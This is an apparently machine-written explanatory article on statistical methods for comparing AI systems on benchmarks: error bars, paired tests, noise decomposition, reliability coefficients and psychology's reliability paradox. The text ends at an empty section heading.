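# Benchmarks that measure differences between AI systems rather than population-average performance

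## What a benchmark averages over, and what a difference between systems is

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. They nearly always publish the results as an average, such as the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. Developers cite these averages when they release a model, and buyers and policymakers use them to compare products. A benchmark built to measure differences has the narrower purpose of showing whether two systems differ, on what, and by how much, even when their averages are the same.

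Researchers have proposed several ways to measure differences between systems. Some would keep the averages and calculate their uncertainty properly. Others borrow from individual-differences research, the branch of psychology that studies how people differ from one another instead of how the typical person behaves. Test designers have tried keeping only the questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and other researchers search for inputs on which two models disagree. All of these approaches start from a table of many results, which a benchmark score reduces to one number.

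### The table behind a score

The table has four dimensions: models, items, prompts and attempts. An item is a single question, task or scenario. An evaluator can present the same item through different prompts by rewording the instruction, reordering the answer options or adding worked examples. Each prompt can also be run many times, since language models usually generate text partly at random and can fail an item they solved on an earlier attempt. For example, ten models, 500 items, four prompts per item and five attempts per prompt would produce 100,000 graded results, which a leaderboard would reduce to ten scores, one per model.

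Many evaluations collect much less data than this. They use one prompt per item and one attempt per prompt, so the results fit in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo (2026), calls this table a response matrix and lists the sizes of many real ones. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, covers 48 models and 12,257 questions. The one for LiveCodeBench covers 72 models and 1,055 programming problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a result, because older models were tested on 713 or 880 of the problems and newer ones on all of them. Two models' averages on LiveCodeBench may therefore be based on different sets of problems.

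Someone also has to decide what a row represents. When a model works through a scaffold (software that provides tools and turns the model's text into actions), the row represents the model and scaffold together, and a good result may be due as much to the scaffold as to the model.

A benchmark score also depends on how the questions are phrased. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe writing a benchmark as two rounds of sampling, in which the author draws questions from a subject and then draws a phrasing for each one from all the natural ways of asking it. The questions may be a fair sample while the phrasings all carry one author's habits, and a model that answers worse under those habits gets a low average because of the phrasing. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which recorded answers to 2,365 easy science questions under 32 prompt configurations, suggests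 how little a single prompt reveals about a question. For every model, one configuration measured the questions' difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 would mean that configurations agree perfectly. The mean of all 32 reached 0.85 or more for every model that scored above chance.

According to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard item-level results once they have the averages. The paper introduces an archive that so far holds more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had to use average scores alone because many benchmarks provide nothing more detailed. As a result, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common file format for item-level results, in which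 each row records one model's result on one sample and can link to the aggregate score.

### Averages over items and averages over systems

Averaging along a row of the table gives one system's mean over items, which is the figure shown on a leaderboard. Averaging those means over all the systems gives a population average, which is the basis for claims such as "language models show this bias".

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Their main estimate for each task is the mean gap between models and humans, with every model weighted equally. One task, the 2-back, presents a string of letters and asks at each letter whether it matches the one two places earlier. On ordinary letters that did not match, people wrongly reported a match 7.1% of the time and models 32.8%,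 an excess of 25.7 percentage points with an interval from 15.9 to 34.1. This is solid evidence about the population of models, but only 39 of the 54 showed an excess, so it would be wrong to expect any of the other 15 to err more often than people.

Much of the literature on biases in language models has this form. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested behave in line with human cognitive biases, with average susceptibility between 17.8% and 57.3%, and that the strength of the effects varies by bias and by type of model. Averaging can even cancel out opposite tendencies. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models across 54 languages, examines how performance changes with the number of pieces a model's tokenizer cuts the text into. The effect runs in different directions for different models, so a single pooled estimate was near zero, and the analysis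 estimates the effect separately for each model.

Estimating a population average also requires a sample of the population. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and attributed 36% of the variance in one outcome to model identity, but it cautions that its main effects should be taken as specific to those six architectures.

### What a single result consists of

A leaderboard figure at least belongs to one system, but it conceals which items the system passed. To get at that, statisticians split each result in the table into five parts:

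result = overall mean + item effect + model effect + model-by-item interaction + residual

The overall mean is the average of all scores in the table. The item effect is how much easier or harder an item is than the average item, for all models. The model effect is how far a model scores above or below the other models, averaged over items, and differences on a leaderboard are differences in this effect. The model-by-item interaction is how much better or worse a model does on a particular item than the item effect and model effect predict. For example, a model that has memorised a question has a large positive interaction on that item. The residual is the variation in score when the same model is tested on the same item again.

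*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) applies this equation to ten models that rated over 100,000 words on scales such as arousal and morality, five times each. When evaluators also vary the prompt, the equation gains a term for prompts and one for each combination of prompts with the other factors, including a model-by-prompt interaction for models that do unusually well under one wording.

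A small case with invented numbers shows what the model effect can miss.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | pass | fail | fail | 50% |
| Model B | fail | fail | pass | pass | 50% |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the overall mean and both models' averages are 0.5, so there is no model effect. Exactly one model passed each item, so every item also averages 0.5 and there is no item effect. The mean and these two effects predict 0.5 in all eight cells, but every actual result is 0.5 higher or lower. The leaderboard shows a tie, although the two models never passed the same item.

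Two models can have nearly the same average accuracy and still differ on particular kinds of question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their accuracies are 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers, but OpenBuddy does better on the proper order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction with three objects. Two smaller models in the same data differ by four answers on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. One leads by about 30 percentage points where the correct option is A, and the other by about 35 where it is C. A large interaction between model and item can therefore reflect a bias toward certain answer labels more than any skill, and separate tests are needed to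 check for this.

With one attempt per cell, though, an evaluator cannot separate the interaction from the residual. Two models that passed or failed each of the four items above at random, with equal probability, would disagree on all four one time in sixteen. If ten repetitions gave the same passes and fails, the pattern would reflect a real difference between the models, but if each model passed each item about half the time, there would be no interaction. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* therefore concludes that an evaluator who cannot repeat trials should treat the two terms as one.

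The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose one model beats another by 1 on every item in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success, the scale used in many test models). Where the weaker model has a 50% chance of success, the stronger has 73%, and on an easier item where the weaker has 95%, the stronger has 98%. The gap in percentage points varies between items, which counts as interaction, even though the gap in log-odds is constant. A claim that two models have different profiles is safer when their order reverses between items, as it does for OpenBuddy and Smaug, because switching between such scales cannot remove a reversal.

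### Reliability

A difference between two rows is of little use unless it would come back. Reliability means how consistently a test ranks the same systems when someone repeats it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimental psychologists use the word for something else, an effect that nearly every study finds again. To check the consistency of a ranking, researchers either give the test twice or compare the results from two subsets of its items, procedures that *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* lists as test–retest and split-half reliability. The standard summary is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that stable differences between the systems account for:

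intraclass correlation = between-system variance / (between-system variance + error variance + between-session variance)

Between-session variance comes from shifts that affect all scores in the same direction, as when all participants improve with practice or a new automatic grader gives every model lower scores. With only one session, this term drops out. Error variance covers unsystematic changes, in which some systems' scores rise and others fall.

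The intraclass correlation depends on how much the models' true scores vary as well as on the test's error, so a coefficient from one set of models does not carry over to another. In an invented example, a varied group of models has true scores with a variance of 16 and the error variance is 4, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.8. For a few close competitors whose true scores have a variance of 1, the same test with the same error variance gives 0.2.

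Error variance depends on whether it is measured on single inputs or across a whole dataset. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), a study of how models respond to random noise, warns against calculating within-model variance (how much one model's results change on repetition) from a figure for the whole dataset. That figure becomes more stable as the dataset grows, so an evaluator could push the intraclass correlation to any value by choosing the number of items. The study instead measures the variance on single inputs. The reliability of a total score can legitimately depend on test length, because a longer test ranks systems more consistently, but the coefficient then applies only to a test of that length.

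A score over many items is much more reliable than a single response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the variance of pass/fail results is 0.01 for models, 0.08 for items, 0.04 for interaction and 0.12 for the residual. By Stanford AIMS Lab's formula for a single response, reliability is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. For a ranking of models that all took the same 400 items, item variance is left out of the formula because a hard item lowers every model's score alike, and averaging divides the interaction and the residual by 400. Reliability is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16/400), or about 0.96. Anyone claiming that a model would score above a fixed mark on new items has to include the item variance.

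### Four aims

People may compare systems to rank them, describe the profile of each, detect that one has changed, or discover a difference nobody had thought of.

A ranking uses only the model effect. The order should hold on other items of the same kind, so the interaction, which includes a model's special success with the items at hand, counts as error. To build a profile, an evaluator first subtracts the general level and then measures the interaction. Kriegmair and Wulff accordingly look for a model's individuality in this term. Much disagreement about method comes from these two uses of the interaction, because averaging it away makes the ranking steadier but loses the profile.

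*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reliability of a ranking depends on whether it ranks whole systems or models. In its analysis of agent benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, calculated from the same results. A model's fit with a particular scaffold matters to someone buying the whole system, but it misleads someone asking which model is better regardless of scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a safety evaluation, attributes about 58.8% of the random variance to the interaction between model and benchmark, though its estimate of ranking reliability (0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879) is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

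Some studies treat differences between models as error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) measures people and uses models as raters, so disagreement between models about a person counts as error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly averages over models and prompts. Profiles carry a different risk, since what looks like a property of the model may describe its pairing with one instrument. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines this risk by crossing models with several instruments for eliciting preferences.

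Detecting change means comparing a system with its own earlier version, so other systems hardly matter. A change has to exceed the within-model variance, which is how much the unchanged system's results vary when the test is repeated. Total scores detect change poorly. If an update fixes twenty items and breaks twenty others, the total stays the same, and the change is visible only in the results on individual items.

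Discovery requires a search for new items, whereas the other aims presuppose that someone has already chosen them. The search is needed because two models may agree on every item in a table and still diverge on a request that nobody has written down. Each disagreement it finds then has to be tested again with fresh attempts, because a search through enough inputs will find some disagreements by chance alone.

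## The view that averages can separate models if the uncertainty is calculated properly

On this view, average scores are adequate for distinguishing models, and evaluators miss differences because they make statistical mistakes. They test too few items, compare two models as if they had answered different questions, and publish scores without error bars. Standard statistical methods can correct each mistake, and most of these methods work on existing benchmarks.

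### Error bars and the number of items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that its author could have used. A model's average on the sample is then an estimate of its average on the pool, and the standard error measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. For pass/fail items,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

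where p is the share of items the model passed and n is the number of items. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, so called because about 95% of intervals calculated this way from fresh samples would contain the pool average. A model that passes half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and its interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

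Miller illustrates the danger of ignoring this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems but trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. Counting wins would favour Dreadnought. But the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero, while the interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance.

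The formula assumes that the items are independent, and in many benchmarks they are not. MGSM's 2,500 items are translations of 250 problems, and a model that cannot solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Miller's correction adds the covariance between items from the same group. On results from Anthropic's models, it made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. An evaluator who skipped the correction would claim many differences that the data do not support.

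Miller also calculates how many items a comparison needs:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the item-by-item differences / gap²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size. With a plausible variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and detecting a 1.5-point gap takes four times as many.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much scores vary between models that differ only in their random starting values. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. On COPA, a benchmark of 100 items, the ten scores had a standard deviation of 2.15 points, while the ordinary 95% interval for a single model was plus or minus 8.3 points. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, the standard deviation was 0.21 points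 and the interval was plus or minus 0.93 points.

These numbers make variation between training runs look smaller than it is, because a 95% interval extends nearly two standard errors each way. The standard error on HellaSwag is about 0.47 points, which is still more than the variation between runs. On BIG-Bench Hard, the standard error is about 0.55, and the runs varied by 0.87. Two models trained with the same method can therefore clearly differ on that benchmark. Someone comparing training methods needs several runs of each, however good the error bars on each run are.

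### Paired comparison

When two models take the same items, a hard item tends to lower both scores. An evaluator can remove the effect of this shared difficulty by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error from the differences. Miller points out that this improvement needs no new data, only the item-level results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each attempt 1,000 items once. A scores 80% and B scores 78%.

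| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| A fails | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The unpaired calculation uses only the totals. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000), or about 1.8 points, so the 2-point gap is 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time.

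The paired calculation uses the difference on each item, which is +1 on the 40 items that only A solved, −1 on the 20 that only B solved, and 0 on the other 940. The variance of this difference is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02², or 0.0596, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. The same gap is now 2.6 standard errors, and equally good models would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. The unpaired test would need about 5,600 items to be as precise.

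The sign test, a simpler calculation, gives nearly the same answer. The models disagreed on 60 items, and A won 40 of them. If a fair coin had decided each one, A would have won about 30, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 40 wins is again about 2.6 standard deviations above chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the two methods generally agree with each other and with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the items.

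Pairing helps less when the models disagree more often. If A alone had solved 90 items and B alone 70, the gap would still be 2 points, but the paired standard error would be 1.3 points and the gap only 1.6 standard errors. This case is probably more common. Wang compared all pairs of models of similar accuracy on many benchmarks and found that, with one attempt per item, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). At 80% accuracy that is 0.16, which implies about 160 disagreements per 1,000 items. A count as low as 60 would be plausible for closely related models, such as successive versions of one model.

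In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used both paired and unpaired tests on real scores. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks, once each, and scored the answers for imagination, meaning novelty that the prompt permits. They then compared all 1,653 pairs of the 58 models that had a usable score on every task. Because so many tests would produce dozens of false alarms, they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false claims among the differences found to 5%. The paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test separated 54 pairs, while the unpaired Mann–Whitney test separated none.

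This result supports pairing, but even the better test failed to separate 97% of the pairs. Differences between items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. Pairing removes the variance between items but leaves the other 25.1%, which combines the model-by-item interaction with the residual and is about sixty times the variance between models. With these shares, the earlier formula for the reliability of a ranking gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.41/(0.41 + 25.1/80), or 0.57, for 80 items, which is the value Tang and colleagues report. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 245 items. The shortage of items therefore explains much of the failure to separate pairs, although many of the 58 models may also be nearly equal on this trait. When the same 80 answers were scored for hallucination, reliability was 0.77,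 so a number of items that is enough for one trait may be too few for another.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Pairing removes shared difficulty but leaves the luck of individual attempts. Wang separates the two sources of uncertainty that remain. Prediction noise is Wang's name for the residual, the variation between attempts at the same item. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains one set of items when its author could have chosen another. If both models attempt each item the same number of times, the standard error of the gap between them is

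standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance/attempts)/items)

Further attempts at the same questions reduce only prediction noise. Data noise matters whenever the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about questions outside the test. It would not matter for a driving-theory exam with a published list of questions, where the only aim is to answer those questions correctly.

Wang estimates how large the gap between two typical models must be to be significant at the 5% level when each model passes about half of HumanEval.

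| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over attempts | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over attempts | 2–4 points |

Either remedy alone leaves one large source of error in place, but using both can make the test several times as sensitive on the same 164 problems.

Averaging helps this much because models of similar accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and used them to compare two kinds of noise. Paired data noise measures how much the true gap between two models varies from item to item, which is the model-by-item interaction for that pair. Prediction noise comes from chance variation in a model's answers to the same item. Measured as standard errors, paired data noise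 was typically less than half of prediction noise, so the interaction typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance. This is a serious argument for the view because it suggests that a table with one attempt per cell greatly exaggerates how different two models' profiles are.

The gain can be even larger when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired test with one prediction per task showed a gap of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results of five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

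However, extra attempts have diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where item difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt cuts the variance of one model's score by a third and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of items.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduces prediction noise, but Miller advises against it. If a model answers one true/false item correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at zero temperature it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the prediction noise but increases data noise, because the items now differ more from each other. Wang observed this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, where prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data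 noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature can therefore make two models' profiles look more distinct without making the comparison more precise.

A simple calculation can also misestimate the two kinds of noise when each item has only a few attempts. With five attempts, each item's average still contains some random variation, which the calculation counts as a real difference between items. In Wang's simulations on MATH500, this caused an error of about 70% even with 2,000 items. Correcting for the number of attempts reduced the error.

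Wang's measurements all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and they leave out Miller's correction for grouped items. The pattern may not hold for ratings of style or for preferences. Wang also rejects a common excuse for small benchmarks of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), some of which have fewer than 100 tasks. On ordinary hard tasks, two models can each beat the other by chance even if neither can pass by guessing, and each long attempt yields only a single pass or fail. The benchmarks' designers may believe that hard tasks nobody can pass by guessing need less repetition, which would be true of a famous unsolved problem, where one success is enough.

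### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Error bars show how precise a result is once the test is over. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) look for a way to predict which benchmarks will separate models. They study language model development, where researchers train small models on competing datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. This works well if the small models rank in the same order on a benchmark as large models trained on the same datasets.

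They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score)/mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints/mean score

Signal is how far apart the models' scores are, and noise is how much a model's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training, when the model itself hardly changes. To check that this convenient measure of noise reflects more than the timing of a checkpoint, the researchers trained twenty more models, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the training data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise closely tracked the noise from both sources, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (R² is the share of variation in one quantity that another explains).

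The main test used models trained on 25 datasets, at sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. They call the share of matching pairs "decision accuracy", and guessing would give 50%. A benchmark's ratio of signal to noise correlated with its decision accuracy at 0.79, which accounts for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The ratio is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which benchmarks to trust.

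Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of raising the ratio. In one, they ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by their individual ratios and kept the 16 with the highest. Decision accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, even though the test was much shorter. Poor questions may partly explain this. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. The advice to add more items therefore doesn't always hold, because bad items can make a benchmark worse.

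They next averaged each model's score over several late checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. The change was small on most of the individual benchmarks they list, and slightly negative on a few.

Replacing pass/fail scoring with bits per byte had a much larger effect. This measure is based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length, so a model's score on an item can improve long before the model starts to pass it. On Minerva MATH, where small models almost never succeed, the ratio rose from 1.9 to more than 87. Decision accuracy for models of 150 million parameters rose from 51%, which is near chance, to 90%. In their ten training runs, Madaan and colleagues had also found higher ratios for continuous scores than for pass/fail scores on every benchmark where they compared the two.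 But bits per byte measures something different from pass/fail scoring, since a model can assign a higher probability to the reference answer and still never produce it. The method also works only for models whose probabilities are accessible.

This framework has two weaknesses for comparing finished models. Its signal depends on the best and worst models in the group, so a benchmark can have a high signal-to-noise ratio even if the models in between are indistinguishable. It also measures noise by testing successive checkpoints on the same items, which omits data noise. Wang makes the second criticism of training curves in general, but adds that they are still a fair guide when prediction noise is much larger than data noise.

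### Runs that vary more than expected

All the formulas for repeated attempts assume that the attempts are independent. If they are, and a model passes an item with a fixed probability, the number of passes in ten attempts follows the binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek argue in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results from repeated evaluations, especially of agents, often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, a pattern called overdispersion.

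Its effect on the error bars can be large. If r is the correlation between attempts, then

variance of the pass rate = p(1 − p)/attempts × (1 + (attempts − 1) × r)

When r is zero, this is the binomial formula. For a hypothetical item with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the standard deviation of the pass rate over ten attempts is 22 points, while the binomial formula predicts 16. Over a hundred attempts, the binomial formula predicts 5 points, but the standard deviation stays above 16 because correlated attempts share some random variation that averaging doesn't remove.

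Buran and Čadek modelled results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, by giving each agent one ability and each task one difficulty. Adding one parameter for overdispersion markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The underestimate therefore mostly affects claims about agents with similar abilities.

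The remedy depends on the cause of the extra variation. Attempts made on the same day may share a slow server or a faulty tool, in which case an evaluator should spread them over separate sessions. But a statistical model that allows only one ability per agent will also fit badly if some agents are unusually good at particular tasks. In that case, the apparent noise is a real difference between the agents. A single parameter for excess variance cannot distinguish between these two causes.

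### The uncertainty of a ranking

A confidence interval also depends on what the evaluator assumes would be sampled again if the evaluation were repeated. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) demonstrate this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* with 15 models that had answered MMLU questions under 100 different prompts. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, for a total of 570,000 graded answers per model.

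They report an interval for each model's rank rather than for its score. They compare each model with every other model using a paired test, correct for the number of tests, and count the significant wins and losses. If a model is significantly worse than three of the other 14 and significantly better than eight, its interval runs from fourth to seventh.

When they treated every graded answer as a separate observation, the 15 models had a clear order. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The gaps between the models' averages were the same in both analyses, but the standard errors differed because the models' relative performance varied considerably from subject to subject. The clear order returned when they treated the prompts as the sample, even when they used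 only 57 prompts to match the number of subjects. For these models, the choice of subjects therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of prompt.

All of these intervals are valid, but the narrow ones support a claim about those questions in those subjects, while the wide ones support a claim about new subjects. A leaderboard's readers usually want to know about new subjects, so an evaluator who treats every answer as independent will tend to overstate how certain the results are. Someone who picks out the top model after seeing the results needs even wider intervals that cover all 15 ranks at once.

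Even the wider intervals treat the subjects as a random sample, which is hard to defend because nobody chose MMLU's subjects at random. Miller's assumption that the items are drawn at random from a larger pool is hard to defend for the same reason. Standard errors also don't include any bias that all the items share, such as one author's phrasing.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance, because any gap becomes significant with enough data. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated their analyses, testing whether one model beat another by more than 2 percentage points. The ranks then overlapped in all three analyses, including the two that had produced a clear order.

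### Differences that cancel in the average

Even with properly calculated uncertainty, averages cannot separate two models that have the same average, even if the two never pass the same item. If A alone had solved 30 items in the worked example and B alone another 30, the gap would be zero, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The 60 disagreements would only add to that standard error, even if each model would solve its 30 items again on every run. With a million items in the same proportions, the standard error would shrink to 0.02 points, and the evaluator would conclude with great confidence that the models are equal.

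An average can also favour the wrong model for a particular use. In one of Wang's examples, model A passes every item 10% of the time, while model B always passes half the items and never passes the rest. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%, and more data would only confirm this. But where a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user could eventually solve every item by rerunning A, while rerunning B would still solve only half.

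Defenders of averages can reply that an evaluator should calculate them separately for each type of item. This recovers differences between types if someone has sorted the items in advance, but it leaves fewer items for each comparison. With 100 questions per subject, Neuhof and Benjamini could distinguish several groups of models on clinical knowledge but found almost no differences among the 15 models on virology.

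## The view that tasks with a stable average effect separate individuals poorly

Larger samples and paired tests make an average more precise, but they cannot create differences between systems that barely differ on the task. Psychologists have met this problem with some of their best-established tasks. A task that has nearly the same effect on everyone is excellent for demonstrating the effect but may be poor at showing who is more affected. On this view, anyone comparing individuals should be wary of tasks that became popular because their average results are stable.

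### Experimental and correlational psychology

In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) traced the problem to a split within the field. Experimental psychologists change a condition and measure the effect on behaviour. Correlational psychologists study the variation that already exists between people, social groups or species, and look for what it correlates with.

Experimental and correlational psychologists each treat the other's subject as a nuisance. To an experimenter, differences between people who received the same treatment are error, and Cronbach lists ways to get rid of them, such as using animals with controlled heredity, recruiting people from a narrow subculture, or testing enough people to get a stable average. The correlational psychologist, he wrote, is "in love with just those variables the experimenter left home to forget", and wants everyone to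 receive the same treatment because differences in treatment would obscure the differences between people.

Cronbach thought that some questions need both methods. For example, to find out whether a test measures anxiety, researchers have to check that it separates groups who should differ and that scores rise in situations that should cause anxiety.

His distinction fits research on language models fairly well. A study of whether language models share a human bias is an experiment with models as its subjects, and it works better when they behave alike. Someone choosing between two models is asking a correlational question, which can be answered only if the models behave differently.

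### The reliability paradox

Hedge and colleagues studied what happens when researchers use tasks from experimental psychology to rank people. In an invented example, 50 people do a task in which a distraction slows them down by 50 milliseconds on average, and the error in measuring each person's slowdown has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. How well the task ranks these people then depends on how much the true slowdown varies from person to person.

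| Standard deviation between people | t for the average effect | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 19.6 | 0.31 |
| 40 ms | 8.3 | 0.88 |

The t value is the average effect divided by its standard error, and anything above about 2 counts as significant. In the first row, the variance of people's measured slowdowns is 10² + 15², or 325, which gives a standard deviation of 18 and a standard error of 18/√50, or 2.55. Dividing the average slowdown of 50 by 2.55 gives a t value of 19.6, but reliability is only 100/325, or about 0.31.

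In the second row, people vary more, so the average is less certain and t falls by more than half. But the measurement error is now small relative to the variation between people, so the ranking is much more consistent. An experimenter would prefer the task in the first row. Hedge and colleagues suggest that generations of experimenters have kept the tasks that gave dependable averages, and so have selected for small differences between people.

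To test this, they gave seven well-known tasks to students in three studies, which began with 50, 62 and 42 participants. Each student did the tasks twice, three weeks apart, at the same time of day and in the same order. One was the flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the symbols around it. People respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and the extra time is called the flanker cost. These are the results from the first study, where each condition had 240 trials per session.

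| Flanker measure | Reliability | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, arrows agree | 0.74 | 24 ms |
| Response time, arrows conflict | 0.66 | 32 ms |
| Flanker cost (conflict minus agree) | 0.40 | 15 ms |

The cost had the smallest error of the three measures and the lowest reliability. Its estimated reliability of 0.40 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.61, and the estimate from the second study was 0.57. Other tasks had lower reliability. People generally recognise a large letter faster than the small letters that compose it, and this effect was about the same size in both sessions, yet its estimated reliability was zero. Errors in a task that requires people to withhold a key press were more reliable, at 0.76 in both studies that used the task.

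When Hedge and colleagues compared the two halves of a single session, most of the main measures were about as unreliable as they had been over three weeks, which suggests that changes in the students over that time were not the main cause. The same students could be ranked more reliably by their answers to an impulsivity questionnaire, which had reliabilities of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The most likely explanation is that the students differed too little on the tasks for the differences to stand out from the error.

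Unreliable scores also hide relationships between tasks. On average, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 between them appears as 0.30. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting it then takes 84 people instead of 29. A psychologist may be able to recruit the extra 55, but someone studying language models may not find enough models, and many of those available are closely related.

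### Why subtraction lowers reliability

The flanker cost is a difference score, calculated by subtracting a person's result in one condition from their result in another. Subtraction removes whatever affects both conditions equally, including how fast the person generally is. Someone who responds slowly when the arrows agree usually responds slowly when they conflict. For the true scores,

variance of the difference = variance in A + variance in B − 2 × covariance of A and B

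so the more closely the two conditions go together, the less variation between people remains.

If we ignore shifts between sessions that affected everyone, the reliabilities and errors in the table imply that people's true response times in the flanker task had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds when the arrows agreed and 45 when they conflicted. The true difference between the two times had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds. Subtracting one time from the other therefore removed just over 90% of the variance between people, but only 60% to 80% of the error variance.

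Subtracting one measurement from the other reduced the error to 15 milliseconds. If the errors in the two conditions had been independent, the difference would have had an error of √(24² + 32²), or 40 milliseconds. Much of the error must therefore have been common to both conditions, as when someone was slow throughout one session, and the subtraction removed that too.

Difference scores can still be reliable if the baseline hardly varies between people. People rarely made mistakes when the arrows agreed, so subtracting them changed little. In the second study, the flanker cost in errors had a reliability of 0.72, higher than that of either condition alone.

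Researchers still have reason to subtract response times between conditions, even though raw response times rank people more consistently. Much of the raw ranking reflects general speed, which correlates with general intelligence. To measure how well people ignore distractions, a researcher has to take speed out somehow, and may be left with very little variation to measure.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

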